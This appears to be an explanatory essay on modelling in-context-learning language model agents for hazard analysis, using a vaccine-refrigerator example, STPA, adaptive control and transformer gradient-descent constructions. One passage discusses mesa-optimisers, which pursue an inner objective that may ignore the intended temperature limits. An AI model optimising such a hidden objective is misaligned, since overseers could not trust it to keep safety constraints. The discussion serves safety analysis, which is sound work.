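# Does an AI agent that learns in context have a fixed control algorithm or a changing control law?

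## Controllers, language model agents and hazard analysis

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and chooses again. Developers normally finish training the model before deploying the agent, so the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the agent runs. The agent's behaviour still changes, because before each action the model reads a record of what has happened so far. An agent with a hundred entries in that record can act quite differently from an identical agent with none.

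Engineers can describe an AI agent that learns in context as a fixed controller with a growing internal state, or as a controller whose rule for choosing actions changes as it works. The choice matters most to hazard analysts, because they have to write down how each controller in a system chooses its actions and then look for ways that could go wrong.

### A control loop in a vaccine store

A controller, such as a thermostat or a pilot, chooses actions to keep a process within limits. It sends control actions to the process and receives feedback on how the process has responded. Leveson and Thomas (2018) model whole organisations as sets of these control loops, in which managers control operators and operators control machines.

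One example is a refrigerated vaccine store. The *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit* (2026), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes for clinics, sets the refrigerator range at 2 to 8 °C and suggests setting the thermostat to the midpoint, 5 °C. Vaccines lose potency whenever they leave the range, but cold is the greater danger because a single exposure to 0 °C or colder can destroy a refrigerated vaccine's potency completely. Lost potency cannot be restored, and the vial may look normal afterwards.

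Suppose an agent runs the cooling. Once an hour it receives a reading from a data logger, an instrument that records the temperature at set intervals, and it sets the cooling effort from 0% (off) to 100% (full power). The store is the controlled process, the cooling effort is the control action and the reading is the feedback. The agent needs the reading because other things also affect the temperature, such as warm deliveries and, as CDC warns, a door that does not close properly. A probe too near a wall or a vent can read warmer or colder than the vaccine, and even a good logger has an uncertainty of about half a degree, so a reading of 2.4 °C may mean that the store has already left the range.

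A simple controller could do the job without a language model. It could set the effort to 40% at a reading of 5 °C, adding ten percentage points for every degree above that and subtracting ten for every degree below. A reading of 6.0 °C would then give 50% and a reading of 6.4 °C would give 54%, both today and in a year's time. Control theorists call a rule like this, which maps what a controller observes to what it does, a control law.

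### What the agent consists of

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou et al., 2026) defines a model as a learned function from context to output, y = LM(c), where the context c is the text the model reads to produce its next output. The weights determine this function, so if they are frozen, the same context always gives the same output, or the same probability distribution over outputs if the software samples at random. A model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next.

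The harness is the software around the model that carries information from one call to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the infrastructure that turns a stateless text-completion engine into a stateful agent. Every hour, the vaccine store's harness fetches the new reading and combines it with the instruction to hold 5 °C, the log of earlier hours and any saved notes to form the model's context. It then calls the model, which outputs a cooling effort. The harness passes that number to the refrigeration unit through a tool, a function that lets the model act on something outside itself, and adds a line to the log.

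The log cannot grow indefinitely because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's engineering post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes two remedies. In compaction, the model summarises a context that has nearly reached its limit, and the harness starts a fresh context from the summary. In note-taking, the agent writes to files outside the context and loads them again later. Stored text that outlasts a session is the agent's memory.

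Anthropic cautions that aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. Notes can instead go out of date, so "the door sticks, 60% only just holds the temperature" could still enter the context in March even though someone repaired the hinge in January. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, treats the interface that exposes or hides stored material as part of memory. An agent's internal state is everything it carries from one step to the next that affects its actions, so it includes the context, the memory and whatever else the harness keeps.

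Pan and colleagues showed how much the harness matters by running one model, gpt-5.4-mini, in several harnesses on the same sets of tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of long command-line jobs, the model succeeded on 36.0% of tasks inside a harness written in code, and on 57.3% when a general coding agent received a plain-language version of the same policy as instructions. Part of that gap may come from poor fit, because an automated search had produced the code harness using a different model. On a test of desktop computer use, the harnesses scored within two points of each other. Even so, an analyst who wants to know what controls the vaccine store has to count the model and its harness together. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, likewise locates agency in the coupling of the two.

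### Three lines of a log

Here is a morning in the vaccine store, with invented figures that keep the arithmetic easy.

```
09:00   reading 6.0 °C   cooling set to 50%
10:00   reading 6.4 °C   cooling set to 60%
11:00   reading 6.4 °C   cooling set to 95%
```

The readings at 10:00 and 11:00 are identical, but the actions differ widely. Nobody retrained anything in between, but by 11:00 the log contains the results of two settings. The store warmed by 0.4 °C in an hour at 50% and stayed level in an hour at 60%, so ten more points of effort leave it about 0.4 °C cooler after an hour. Cooling the store from 6.4 °C to 5 °C within the hour therefore takes 35 points more than the 60% that held it level, or 95%.

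This is in-context learning: a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples or experience in its context, while its weights stay the same. A real model might respond more weakly to such a log, or miss the pattern. Developers rely on the general effect, and Anthropic strongly advises them to include a few well-chosen examples in a prompt to show the model what they expect.

Suppose the cooling has so little effect because a delivery at 09:00 left the door ajar. The learning helps in this case, since the agent brings the store back to 5 °C in an hour. The simple controller's fixed control law would let the store warm to 7.0 °C, where the law sets exactly the 60% cooling that holds the temperature steady, and the store would stay there until someone noticed the door.

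As the context fills, an agent's behaviour can also change in ways that aren't learning. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, a habit sometimes called "context anxiety". Anthropic's engineers responded by adding context resets to the harness. The agent in the vaccine store may therefore behave differently in hour 400 than in hour 4, even if every reading in between was normal.

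### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. Traditional methods focus on components that break, but Leveson and Thomas argue in their STPA handbook that accidents also happen when every component does what its designers intended. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, sensors in the legs produced a false signal of contact with the ground. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

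STPA has four steps. The first defines the purpose of the analysis. The analyst asks stakeholders which losses they will not accept. For the vaccine store, these might be patients receiving doses that do not protect them, and the destruction of the stock. The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Here the hazard is that the store goes below 2 °C or above 8 °C with vaccine inside. A broken compressor is a possible cause of this hazard, not a hazard itself. Finally, the analyst restates the hazard as a constraint on the whole system, which is that the store must stay between 2 and 8 °C whenever it holds vaccine.

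In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. The agent sits above the refrigeration unit, and the vaccine coordinator, a staff member whom CDC asks every facility to appoint, sits above the agent. The coordinator records the lowest and highest temperatures at the start of each workday and reviews the data at least weekly. In the example, the coordinator can also rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. An arrow means only that a channel exists, not that the controller below will obey.

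The third step identifies unsafe control actions, meaning actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A missing action can also be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can be unsafe.

| Way in which control is unsafe | Example in the vaccine store |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide the action | The agent leaves the cooling at 50% while the store is at 7.8 °C and warming |
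| The controller provides the action | The agent sets 95% while the store is at 6.4 °C and the door is shut |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent raises the cooling only after a warm delivery has pushed the store past 8 °C |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps the cooling at 95% after the store has returned to 5 °C |

The conditions in the right-hand column describe the true state of the store, as Leveson and Thomas insist they should. It would be a mistake at this stage to write "The agent sets 95% because it wrongly assumes that the door is open", because that mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes.

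The fourth step identifies loss scenarios, which describe what could cause a controller to issue an unsafe control action or prevent a safe one from taking effect. For example, a valve might jam after the agent sends the right command.

STPA now has an engineering standard, SAE J3307, which is also built on four major steps (Vernacchia, 2025, *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*). *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for controllers that learn by trial and error, makes writing safety requirements a fifth step, whereas the handbook derives them along the way. It justifies the adaptation by arguing that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting when the controller is a trained neural network, as in a language model agent.

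### Two parts inside every controller

To explain why a controller acted unsafely, STPA divides the controller's internals into two parts. The process model holds the controller's beliefs about the process it controls, and the control algorithm selects actions using those beliefs and earlier inputs and outputs. The term "beliefs" implies no theory of machine minds. Leveson explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that in software the process model may simply be the values of some variables. Thomas (2024) analyses the Mars lander in these terms in *STPA Introduction*. The control algorithm was right to shut off the engines once the craft was down, but it acted on a process model that falsely placed the craft on the ground.

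A process model becomes false when feedback is wrong, late or absent, or when the controller misreads correct feedback. A control algorithm can be flawed from the start, designers can implement a good one badly, or it can become inadequate as conditions change. Thomas includes "incorrect modification or adaptation" among the flaws of control algorithms, so the method can cover controllers that alter themselves.

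A loss scenario for the vaccine store shows why the division is awkward for an agent that learns in context. The door has been ajar since 09:00, and someone shuts it at 10:55, too late to affect the 11:00 reading. The store has no door sensor, so at 11:00 the agent sets 95% based on its log. With the door shut, 30% is enough to hold the temperature, and each ten points above that lowers it by 0.8 °C an hour. The extra 65 points cool the store by 5.2 °C, to 1.2 °C at noon, which is below the limit. The 60% that the agent chose for the same reading an hour earlier would have brought the store to a harmless 4.0 °C.

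No component failed. The agent's estimate of the effect of ten points of cooling was accurate for two hours and wrong in the third. An analyst could classify the error as a false belief in the process model or as a flaw in the control algorithm, and the boundary between the two is disputable.

### The question

Let h be everything the agent has read up to a given hour: its instructions, its log, any notes and the latest reading. A function F maps h to a cooling effort. F has to include the harness as well as the model, because the harness determines how much of h reaches the context. As long as nobody changes the weights or the harness, F is the same at 11:00 as at 10:00, and only its input has grown.

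Now let r be the latest reading alone. At 10:00 the rule from r to a cooling effort, g₁₀, gives 60% for a reading of 6.4 °C. At 11:00 the rule is g₁₁, which gives 95% for the same reading, so the control law in this narrower sense changed within the hour. Both accounts are true of the same agent, and a short proof shows that either can be rewritten as the other. It remains open whether the hazard analysis should treat the fixed F or the changing g as the control algorithm.

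The answer affects what the analyst has to test, limit and review. If the algorithm is F, tests must vary the whole history, because a trial with a three-line log is weak evidence of how the agent will behave with a log of four hundred lines. The natural limits are then on what may enter the context and memory. If the algorithm is g, the analyst tests the rule at the start and must then find out how far it changes. The natural limits are then on that change, such as a cap on how much cooling the agent may add in one hour. A careless choice could do the most harm in review. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some change in a system or its surroundings, planned or unplanned. At the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, tests had once shown that a catalyst did not react with the liquid used to warm the reactors. The catalyst's composition later changed, nobody repeated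 the tests, and in 2014 a reactor exploded. An analyst who records the agent as a fixed algorithm could make a similar mistake, because a log that grows by one line an hour would never be treated as a modification that requires a new review.

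## Writing the same agent as a fixed controller and as a changing one

Let yₜ be the temperature reading at hour t, uₜ the cooling effort the agent sets in response, and cₜ the agent's internal state at that hour. The description of the agent as a fixed controller has two rules.

```
uₜ   = π(cₜ, yₜ)
cₜ₊₁ = Φ(cₜ, yₜ, uₜ)
```

The function π does the same job as F, but it takes the latest reading as a separate input from the rest of the history. The function Φ updates the internal state, for instance by adding a line to the log or replacing a full log with a summary. Neither function has a subscript t, because neither changes from hour to hour.

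The changing description has one rule, which does carry a subscript.

```
uₜ = κₜ(yₜ),   where κₜ(y) = π(cₜ, y)
```

Here κₜ is the control law at hour t, written earlier as g₁₀ and g₁₁ for hours 10 and 11. An analyst finds it by fixing the internal state at its value for that hour and letting the reading vary.

Machine learning researchers call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and they often write it in the fixed form. *HeLM* (2026), which describes a memory system for robot arms, starts with a policy whose only inputs are an instruction and the current observation. The same observation can call for different actions depending on what happened before, so *HeLM* adds a written memory as a third input.

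### What a log can show

Suppose two analysts simulate the store, one with each description, starting from the same internal state and temperature and assuming the same deliveries and door openings. In the first hour, one computes π(c, y) and the other computes κ(y). These are equal by definition, so both simulated stores get the same cooling and reach the same next reading, and Φ gives the same next internal state. The same argument applies to every later hour. If the model samples its outputs at random, each possible log has the same probability under both descriptions.

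An analyst can also take a controller whose rule changes with its past and rewrite it as a fixed one. The internal state becomes the complete record so far, and Φ appends each new entry. The function π computes the rule the controller would have after that record and applies it to the new reading. If the rule changes on a timetable, the internal state needs only a clock. This works as long as the internal state contains everything that determines how the rule changes.

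*Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) gives a formal version for Markov decision processes, models in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. If a controller's memory follows a fixed update rule, the process state and the memory together form a new Markov state, and the controller's policy becomes a policy on that larger state. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has an equally general theorem for the changing description. It shows that an observer can view any agent, in any environment, as switching between simpler agents according to its history. *Position* (2026), which argues for letting deployed systems go on learning, makes the connection explicit. Its learning rule takes a history and returns a probability distribution over policies, so in the notation above it takes cₜ and returns κₜ.

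No one can therefore tell from a record of readings and cooling efforts which description is right. The record can show how much κₜ varies and how fast. The vaccine store's log contains a reading of 6.4 °C in two successive hours, and the cooling effort at that reading shifted by 35 percentage points between them. The log contains no evidence about what the agent would have done at 11:00 with a reading of 3 °C. To find out, someone would have to restore the internal state from 11:00 and feed in other readings. A long record may also show whether κₜ settles. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* reserves the name "continual learning agent" for an agent that never stops switching.

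Robot experiments in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) illustrate how large the variation can be. The experimenters paused runs at a set point and replaced the robot's stored history with one from a run that had the opposite target, keeping the current input the same. In all 48 trials for each policy, the robot failed at its original task and went to the other run's target. Even at an early point in the task, when every measurement of the immediate response was ambiguous, all 24 runs under each history later went to the target in that history.

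Tonight's κₜ is therefore not enough to predict next week's. Two vaccine store agents could respond identically to every reading tonight, even though only one has a saved note that calls for 95% cooling on delivery days. An analyst who describes the agent as a changing controller still has to record what makes κₜ change, which means keeping c and Φ in the model.

### One cooling calculation, told twice

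Suppose the door is shut, no deliveries arrive and the store is at 7 °C. Let x be the temperature in degrees above 5 °C, so x starts at 2. Let u now be the cooling effort beyond the level that holds the temperature steady, in units chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Each hour, x_next = x − 0.5u, so the cooling gain, the drop in temperature per unit of effort, is 0.5.

The controller first estimates this gain as 1, twice the true value, and sets u = x / gain. In the first hour it applies 2 units, which would bring the store to 5 °C if the estimate were right, but the store reaches only x = 1. Two units lowered the temperature by one degree, so the controller revises its estimate to 0.5. In the second hour it applies 1 / 0.5 = 2 units, and the store reaches x = 0.

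| Hour | x at the start | Stored estimate of the gain | Multiplier | u | x at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the fixed description, the control law is "divide x by the stored estimate" in both hours, and the estimate changes from 1 to 0.5. In the changing description, the control law is "multiply x by 1" in the first hour and "multiply x by 2" in the second. Both descriptions give the same outputs because the multiplier is one divided by the estimate. A hazard analyst using the fixed description would say that the controller had a false process model and corrected it, while one using the changing description would say that its control algorithm was too weak and then changed.

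Without learning, the controller would halve the distance to the target each hour, and the store would still be at 5.25 °C after three hours. But the learning controller applies no extra cooling at x = 0, so it gets no new evidence about the gain there. Suppose a technician then services the refrigeration unit and the true gain rises to 1. The estimate stays at 0.5, and when a warm delivery next raises the store to 7 °C, the controller applies 4 units and cools it to 3 °C. Åström (1987) warns in *Adaptive Control* that parameter estimates generally converge only if the input signal excites the process enough, and that designers may have to add small disturbances to ensure this.

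Åström's example is almost the same process, an integrator with an unknown gain. Each new output equals the old one plus the gain times the control action, plus random noise. If the gain is known, the best action is the one that would cancel the current error. If it is unknown, the simplest approach is to calculate that action from the current estimate of the gain, as the cooling controller does. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence because the controller acts as if its estimate were certain.

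Åström then derives a more sophisticated controller for the same process. It stores three numbers: the current output, the estimate of the gain and the standard deviation of that estimate. A fixed function, which the designer can compute in advance, turns these numbers into an action. The controller still learns, and it makes trial moves when its estimate is poor. A simplified version, called cautious control, makes no trial moves and only acts more gently when the estimate is uncertain. With an estimate of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, it would apply 1 unit of cooling in the first hour instead of 2. In Åström's simulation, the full controller worked with little difficulty even though the gain varied by a factor of ten and changed sign partway through.

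Åström points out that the designer of an ordinary adaptive controller separates the parameters from the other states, whereas the more sophisticated controller has no such separation. Control theory therefore already includes both ways of writing a controller that learns.

### When engineers call a controller adaptive

In *Adaptive Feedback Control* (1987), a review of the field, Åström held that there was no accepted definition for deciding, by inspecting a controller, whether it is adaptive. His pragmatic answer was to treat adaptive control as a special kind of nonlinear feedback in which some states change quickly and others slowly. The slow states count as parameters, and a controller that adjusts them counts as adaptive.

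An earlier article, *Adaptive Control Theory* in the *Encyclopaedia of Linguistics, Information and Control*, explains why adaptive control is so hard to define. It describes an adaptive controller as a lower level that applies a control policy and an upper level that selects that policy from an allowed set. Whether a given controller has two levels depends on what the engineer counts as a single policy. If each policy is a fixed output voltage, even a simple servo, a motor that constantly corrects its own position, is adaptive because it keeps selecting new voltages.

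The same reasoning applies to the vaccine store. If we define a policy as a constant cooling effort, the simple controller picks a new policy whenever the temperature changes, even though its rule is fixed. It keeps the same policy if we define a policy as a straight line from readings to efforts. The controller that moved its multiplier from 1 to 2 is adaptive if policies are straight lines, but fixed if a policy may depend on the whole history.

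The encyclopaedia article also describes adaptive systems by their behaviour, as systems whose response to the same situation changes. Whether the agent fits this description depends on what a situation includes. The agent faced the same situation at 10:00 and 11:00 if only the reading counts, but different situations if the log counts too.

Åström's separation of fast and slow states avoids some of this arbitrariness, because we can measure how quickly a state changes. It suits conventional adaptive controllers, in which the parameters typically change more slowly than the states (Åström 1989, *Adaptive Control*). Engineers can then replace the fast signals with their averages and study the slow parameters on their own. The theorems supporting this approximation assume a small adaptation gain, which determines how strongly each new error moves the parameters, but the approximation often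 works well even when the gain is large.

The separation between parameters and states holds only partly for a language model's context. The instruction to hold 5 °C may stay the same for a year, and a note about a sticking door may last for months, so both behave like parameters. The log gains a line every hour, as often as the reading changes, so it behaves like an ordinary state. Compaction fits neither pattern, because it replaces hundreds of lines with a summary in a single step after weeks in which nothing was removed.

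Even the short cooling calculation fails Åström's test. The estimate halved in the same hour that the temperature fell by one degree, so it was not a slow state. A control engineer would still readily call the controller adaptive.

Slow change in the text doesn't guarantee slow change in behaviour either. One new line in a log of four hundred is a small edit, but if it records a failed cooling attempt, it may shift the next action by tens of percentage points. An analyst using the test should therefore apply it to κₜ and check whether the control law stays nearly the same for much longer than the store takes to respond to a change in cooling. A language model has no adaptation gain that an engineer could turn down to slow changes in κₜ. Even in conventional adaptive control, Åström found that choosing a small gain does not easily guarantee that the parameters change slowly.

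### Five levels of agency

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) define agency as the authority to change, during operation, the controller's parameters, the choice among controllers, the workflow that connects the components, and the goal. They classify controllers by this authority into five levels, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it.

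| Level | What the controller can change | Example in the vaccine store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, since it executes a fixed policy | The simple controller adds ten points of cooling per degree |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | The agent doubles its multiplier after weak cooling |
| 3 | Which predefined tool or strategy it uses | The agent calls a planning tool when it predicts a large temperature error |
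| 4 | The workflow | The agent inserts a step that estimates the true temperature from noisy readings |
| 5 | The goal and the design of the controller | The agent decides to aim for 4 °C |

The mathematics becomes more complicated as the levels rise. At Level 1 the system is fixed, and at Level 2 it varies with time. At Level 3 it switches between modes, and at Levels 4 and 5 its structure can change while it runs.

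An agent with frozen weights and a growing log is hard to classify in Eslami and Yu's scheme. They state that memory, tool outputs and messages from people influence decisions but "are not themselves decision variables". On that definition, they would call the vaccine store agent autonomous, because it acts without help, but non-agentic as long as its parameters, tools, workflow and goal stay the same, because its control law is then fixed. Yet they title Level 2 "Internal adaptation and memory", and their table of common AI mechanisms puts "memory / context accumulation" at that level, along with reasoning and retrieval.

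Their equations do not remove the tension. The Level 1 controller already takes memory as an input. They introduce Level 2 by making internal states endogenous, meaning that the system's own operation determines how those states evolve. But their general equation for memory, given before any of the levels, already makes memory evolve this way.

In the cooling calculation, the controller produces the same cooling efforts whether it stores 0.5 as a remembered estimate or 2 as a multiplier. With the estimate, it has a fixed law with memory, which is Level 1 under the definition of agency. With the multiplier, it has an adjustable parameter, which makes it Level 2. The level matters because Eslami and Yu's stability conditions limit how fast parameters may change but group memory with the physical process.

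A language model agent's goal, its notes on the cooling gain and its habits of tool use may all be in one body of text, with no separate variable for each. A misleading note could therefore change the temperature the agent aims for as easily as it changes the multiplier. An analyst can use the levels to ask which of these changes the agent can make, but cannot answer that just by knowing that the weights are frozen.

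### Frozen policies and changing policies

Research on agents with memory uses the word "policy" for two different functions. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), a system whose agent stores and improves reusable skills, a formal model called the Stateful Reflective Decision Process makes both visible. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s is:

```
π(a | s, Mₜ) = Σᵢ μ(i | s, Mₜ) · p(a | s, i)
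```

Here Mₜ is the memory at time t, and the sum runs over its items. The retrieval policy μ gives the probability of choosing item i, and p gives the probability that the frozen language model takes action a after reading that item.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the vaccine store's memory contains one note, about a night when the door was shut. With that note in its context, the model sets 95% cooling at 6.4 °C with probability 0.1. The agent then adds a note about the open door, and with that note instead, the model sets 95% with probability 0.9. If the harness retrieves the new note three times in four and the old one otherwise, the probability of 95% cooling rises from 0.1 to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, although the language model, p, has not changed.

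*Memento-Skills* describes its agent in both ways. In a dialogue that accompanies the mathematics, a fictional student gives the changing description, saying that "the LLM doesn't change, but the policy changes because the memory changes". The mathematics gives the fixed description by combining the situation and the memory into one enlarged state, xₜ = (sₜ, Mₜ), on which the process is Markov again.

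A changing memory can have a large practical effect. On two sets of difficult questions, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, the system scored 13.7 and 20.8 percentage points higher than a version with a static skill library, with no change to the language model. Some of the gain may come from a separate component that the developers trained to choose which skill to retrieve.

*MemRL* (2026) has the same formula with a frozen language model, but its retrieval policy learns from experience, so a second part of the agent can change while the weights stay fixed. In other work, the policy is the frozen model itself. According to *MemWM* (2026), which adds memory to a model that predicts the results of an agent's actions, the gains in task success cannot come from policy training because the policy model is frozen throughout.

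*AGM* (2026) describes a robot whose frozen policy receives one subgoal at a time, while a memory outside the policy counts how many the robot has completed. In one task the robot had to put a given number of objects into a bin. It succeeded in 70.0% of trials with four objects, a number that appeared in its training demonstrations, and in 60.0% with five, which did not. Without the memory, the same policy never succeeded with either number. The policy was frozen in every condition, so knowing that it was frozen would not have been enough to predict any of these differences.

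A reader can usually tell which function a researcher means by checking its inputs. A policy that takes memory as an input can stay fixed while the memory grows, but one that takes only the current situation changes whenever the memory does. *Beyond Heuristics* (2025), a framework for managing agents' memory, describes state design as "a modeling choice", and the choice between these two policies is one too.

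### What breaks the frozen assumption

The fixed description requires both π and Φ to stay the same, not just the weights. Several ordinary events can change either one.

Editing the prompt disrupts the fixed-controller description the least. If the vaccine coordinator changes the target from 5 °C to 4 °C, the model and harness stay the same, but Φ no longer accounts for the new internal state, because the change came from outside. The analyst can fix the description by making the coordinator's edits an input to Φ.

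Adding a tool changes the harness. Once a developer connects the agent to a delivery calendar, it can look up tomorrow's shipments and cool the store in advance, which π could not do. The developer has in effect replaced π, even if the model's weights are unchanged.

Self-written skills are harder to classify, because the agent makes the change itself. In *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026), a language model writes and revises small Python functions that summarise the current situation, and the surrounding software runs them after every step. In *Memento-Skills*, the system responds to a failure by rewriting the instructions or code of the skill most responsible, then tests the new version and restores the old one if the test fails. After a run of quiet nights, the vaccine store agent might similarly write a script that holds the cooling at 60% from midnight to six. The script would keep it at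 60% even if someone left the door open.

An analyst can still describe the agent as a fixed controller by counting the script as part of its internal state, since the software that runs scripts has not changed. But that description is not very informative, like calling a computer a fixed machine because its processor stays the same whatever program it runs.

A model swap replaces π. The new model inherits the old one's log and notes, so the internal state stays the same while the function applied to it changes, which is the reverse of in-context learning. At 11:00, the same three lines of log might lead the new model to set 70% instead of 95%.

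Weight updates during use also change π. To make an agent keep what it learns, developers can train the experience into its weights instead of storing it as text, although *MemHarness* (2026) notes that this sacrifices the traceability of explicit memory. In principle, we can still describe the agent as a fixed controller if we count its weights as internal state and the training procedure as part of Φ. Relatedly, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, can approximate a weight-adjusting learning algorithm while its own weights stay fixed. They demonstrated this by converting a network that learned through weight changes into one that did not need them. Some researchers describe in-context learning as an implicit weight update, meaning the weight change that would have the same effect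 on an output as a given piece of context. The stored weights do not change in that case, so the assumption of frozen weights still holds.

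## In-context learning as optimisation inside frozen weights

If a network with frozen weights can train a smaller model on the examples in its context, the smaller model's weights change as the context grows. Saying that the agent has a changing control law is then more than a convenient description. Researchers have proved that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can do this, and have observed it in small transformers trained on simple problems. They still disagree about whether large language models do it.

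### One attention layer as one training step

Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent. They choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and repeatedly move the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A learning rate sets the length of each move.

Suppose the vaccine store's log contains two trials of extra cooling. One extra unit lowered the temperature by 2 °C in an hour, and two extra units lowered it by 4 °C. As pairs of an input x and an output y, the trials are (1, 2) and (2, 4). Let the smaller model have a single weight w and predict that x units lower the temperature by w·x degrees, so that w is an estimate of the cooling gain. The correct value is 2. For N examples and a learning rate η, the loss and the change in w from one step of gradient descent are:

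```
L(w) = (1/2N) · Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²
Δw   = −(η/N) · Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ
```

Suppose w starts at 0 and the step size η/N is 0.1. The errors w·x − y are −2 and −4. Multiplied by their inputs, 1 and 2, the errors sum to −10, so w rises by 1.0. The updated model predicts that three units will lower the temperature by 3.0 °C.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) shows that one layer of a transformer can reach the same prediction while its weights stay fixed. The layer uses attention, which combines information from different parts of the context. A transformer represents each token, a short piece of text, as a vector, and an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by the key of each token it can draw on to get a score, then adds up those tokens' values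 in proportion to their scores. Before adding up the values, most transformers apply a function called softmax, which makes the scores positive and sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues left softmax out, which gives linear attention.

In their construction, a single token holds both the x and the y of an example. The key and the query are simply x. The value is w₀·x − y, the error that the starting weight w₀ makes on that example, and the layer multiplies the final sum by η/N. The layer therefore adds this amount to the y entry of token j:

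```
(η/N) · Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ · xⱼ  =  −Δw · xⱼ
```

The last token encodes the question about three units. It contains x = 3 and, in place of y, −w₀·3, which is 0 here. Only the two trials supply keys and values.

| Trial | Key, x | y | Value, w₀·x − y | Value × key × query of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extra unit | 1 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| Two extra units | 2 | 4 | −4 | −24 |

The last column sums to −30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives −3.0. A later matrix in the network can reverse the sign, which gives 3.0 °C again. The updated weight of 1.0 never has to appear in the calculation.

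A second layer takes a second step. The first layer has also changed the y entries of the two trials from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, the parts of the temperature drops that w = 1.0 does not explain. The second layer applies the same sum to these remainders, which adds 1.5 to the prediction and raises it to 4.5 °C. A second explicit step of gradient descent would raise w to 1.5 and give the same prediction, since 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. Each layer halves the remaining gap to the correct answer of 6.0 °C.

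The number of layers would affect how accurately the controller cools the store. Suppose it has to bring the store from 7 °C down to 5 °C. With the one-layer estimate of 1.0, it applies two units and the store falls to 3 °C. With the two-layer estimate, it applies 1.33 units and the store falls to 4.3 °C.

### What small transformers learn to do

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on a stream of random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. The trained weights matched the construction after a correction for scale. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse together, which suggests that they used the same procedure and didn't just give the same answers.

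Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent, and their predictions matched a variant that also transforms the input data at each step. Adding softmax and the other standard parts of a transformer weakened the match but did not remove it. When x and y arrived as separate tokens, which is closer to how text works, a two-layer network matched only one step of gradient descent. The first layer seemed to be used for copying each y next to its x.

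AI safety researchers call a network like this a mesa-optimiser, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. Training is an optimisation procedure, and here it has produced a network that runs another one, which can have a different objective. In these experiments the inner objective was to reduce squared error on the examples in the context. An inner optimiser like this in the vaccine store would fit the log, and its loss would not include 5 °C or the 2 °C limit.

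Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but they expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process. Language models also let each token draw only on earlier ones. Under that limit, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, the construction becomes online gradient descent, which takes a step for each example in turn, with a step size that never shrinks. That procedure isn't guaranteed to settle on the best answer, so with noisy readings, the estimate of the cooling gain could keep changing however long the log became.

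In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) also proposed that in-context learners hold a smaller model inside themselves, encoded in their activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes its input) and updated as examples arrive. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can take one step of gradient descent on a regression problem, whatever the number of input dimensions. A wider transformer can instead update an exact solution of ridge regression, which finds the best-fitting weights subject to a penalty on large ones, to include one more example.

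Akyürek and colleagues then trained transformers on regression problems and checked which textbook method best predicted their outputs. On eight-dimensional problems without noise, a 16-layer network agreed closely with ordinary least squares, which solves directly for the best-fitting weights, and much less well with one step of gradient descent. The best match changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data. For the vaccine store's two trials, least squares gives a gain of exactly 2 and a prediction of 6.0 °C, so a network of this kind would avoid the overcooling that came from a single gradient step. The researchers could also decode the regression weights from activations in the late layers, which is preliminary evidence that the network held something like an explicit estimate of the gain.

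The procedure that training favours can also depend on the length of the training contexts. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) analysed a tiny two-layer linear transformer whose layers share weights. The best weights only rescale the data when the context has fewer than 15 examples, but also rotate it when there are 15 or more.

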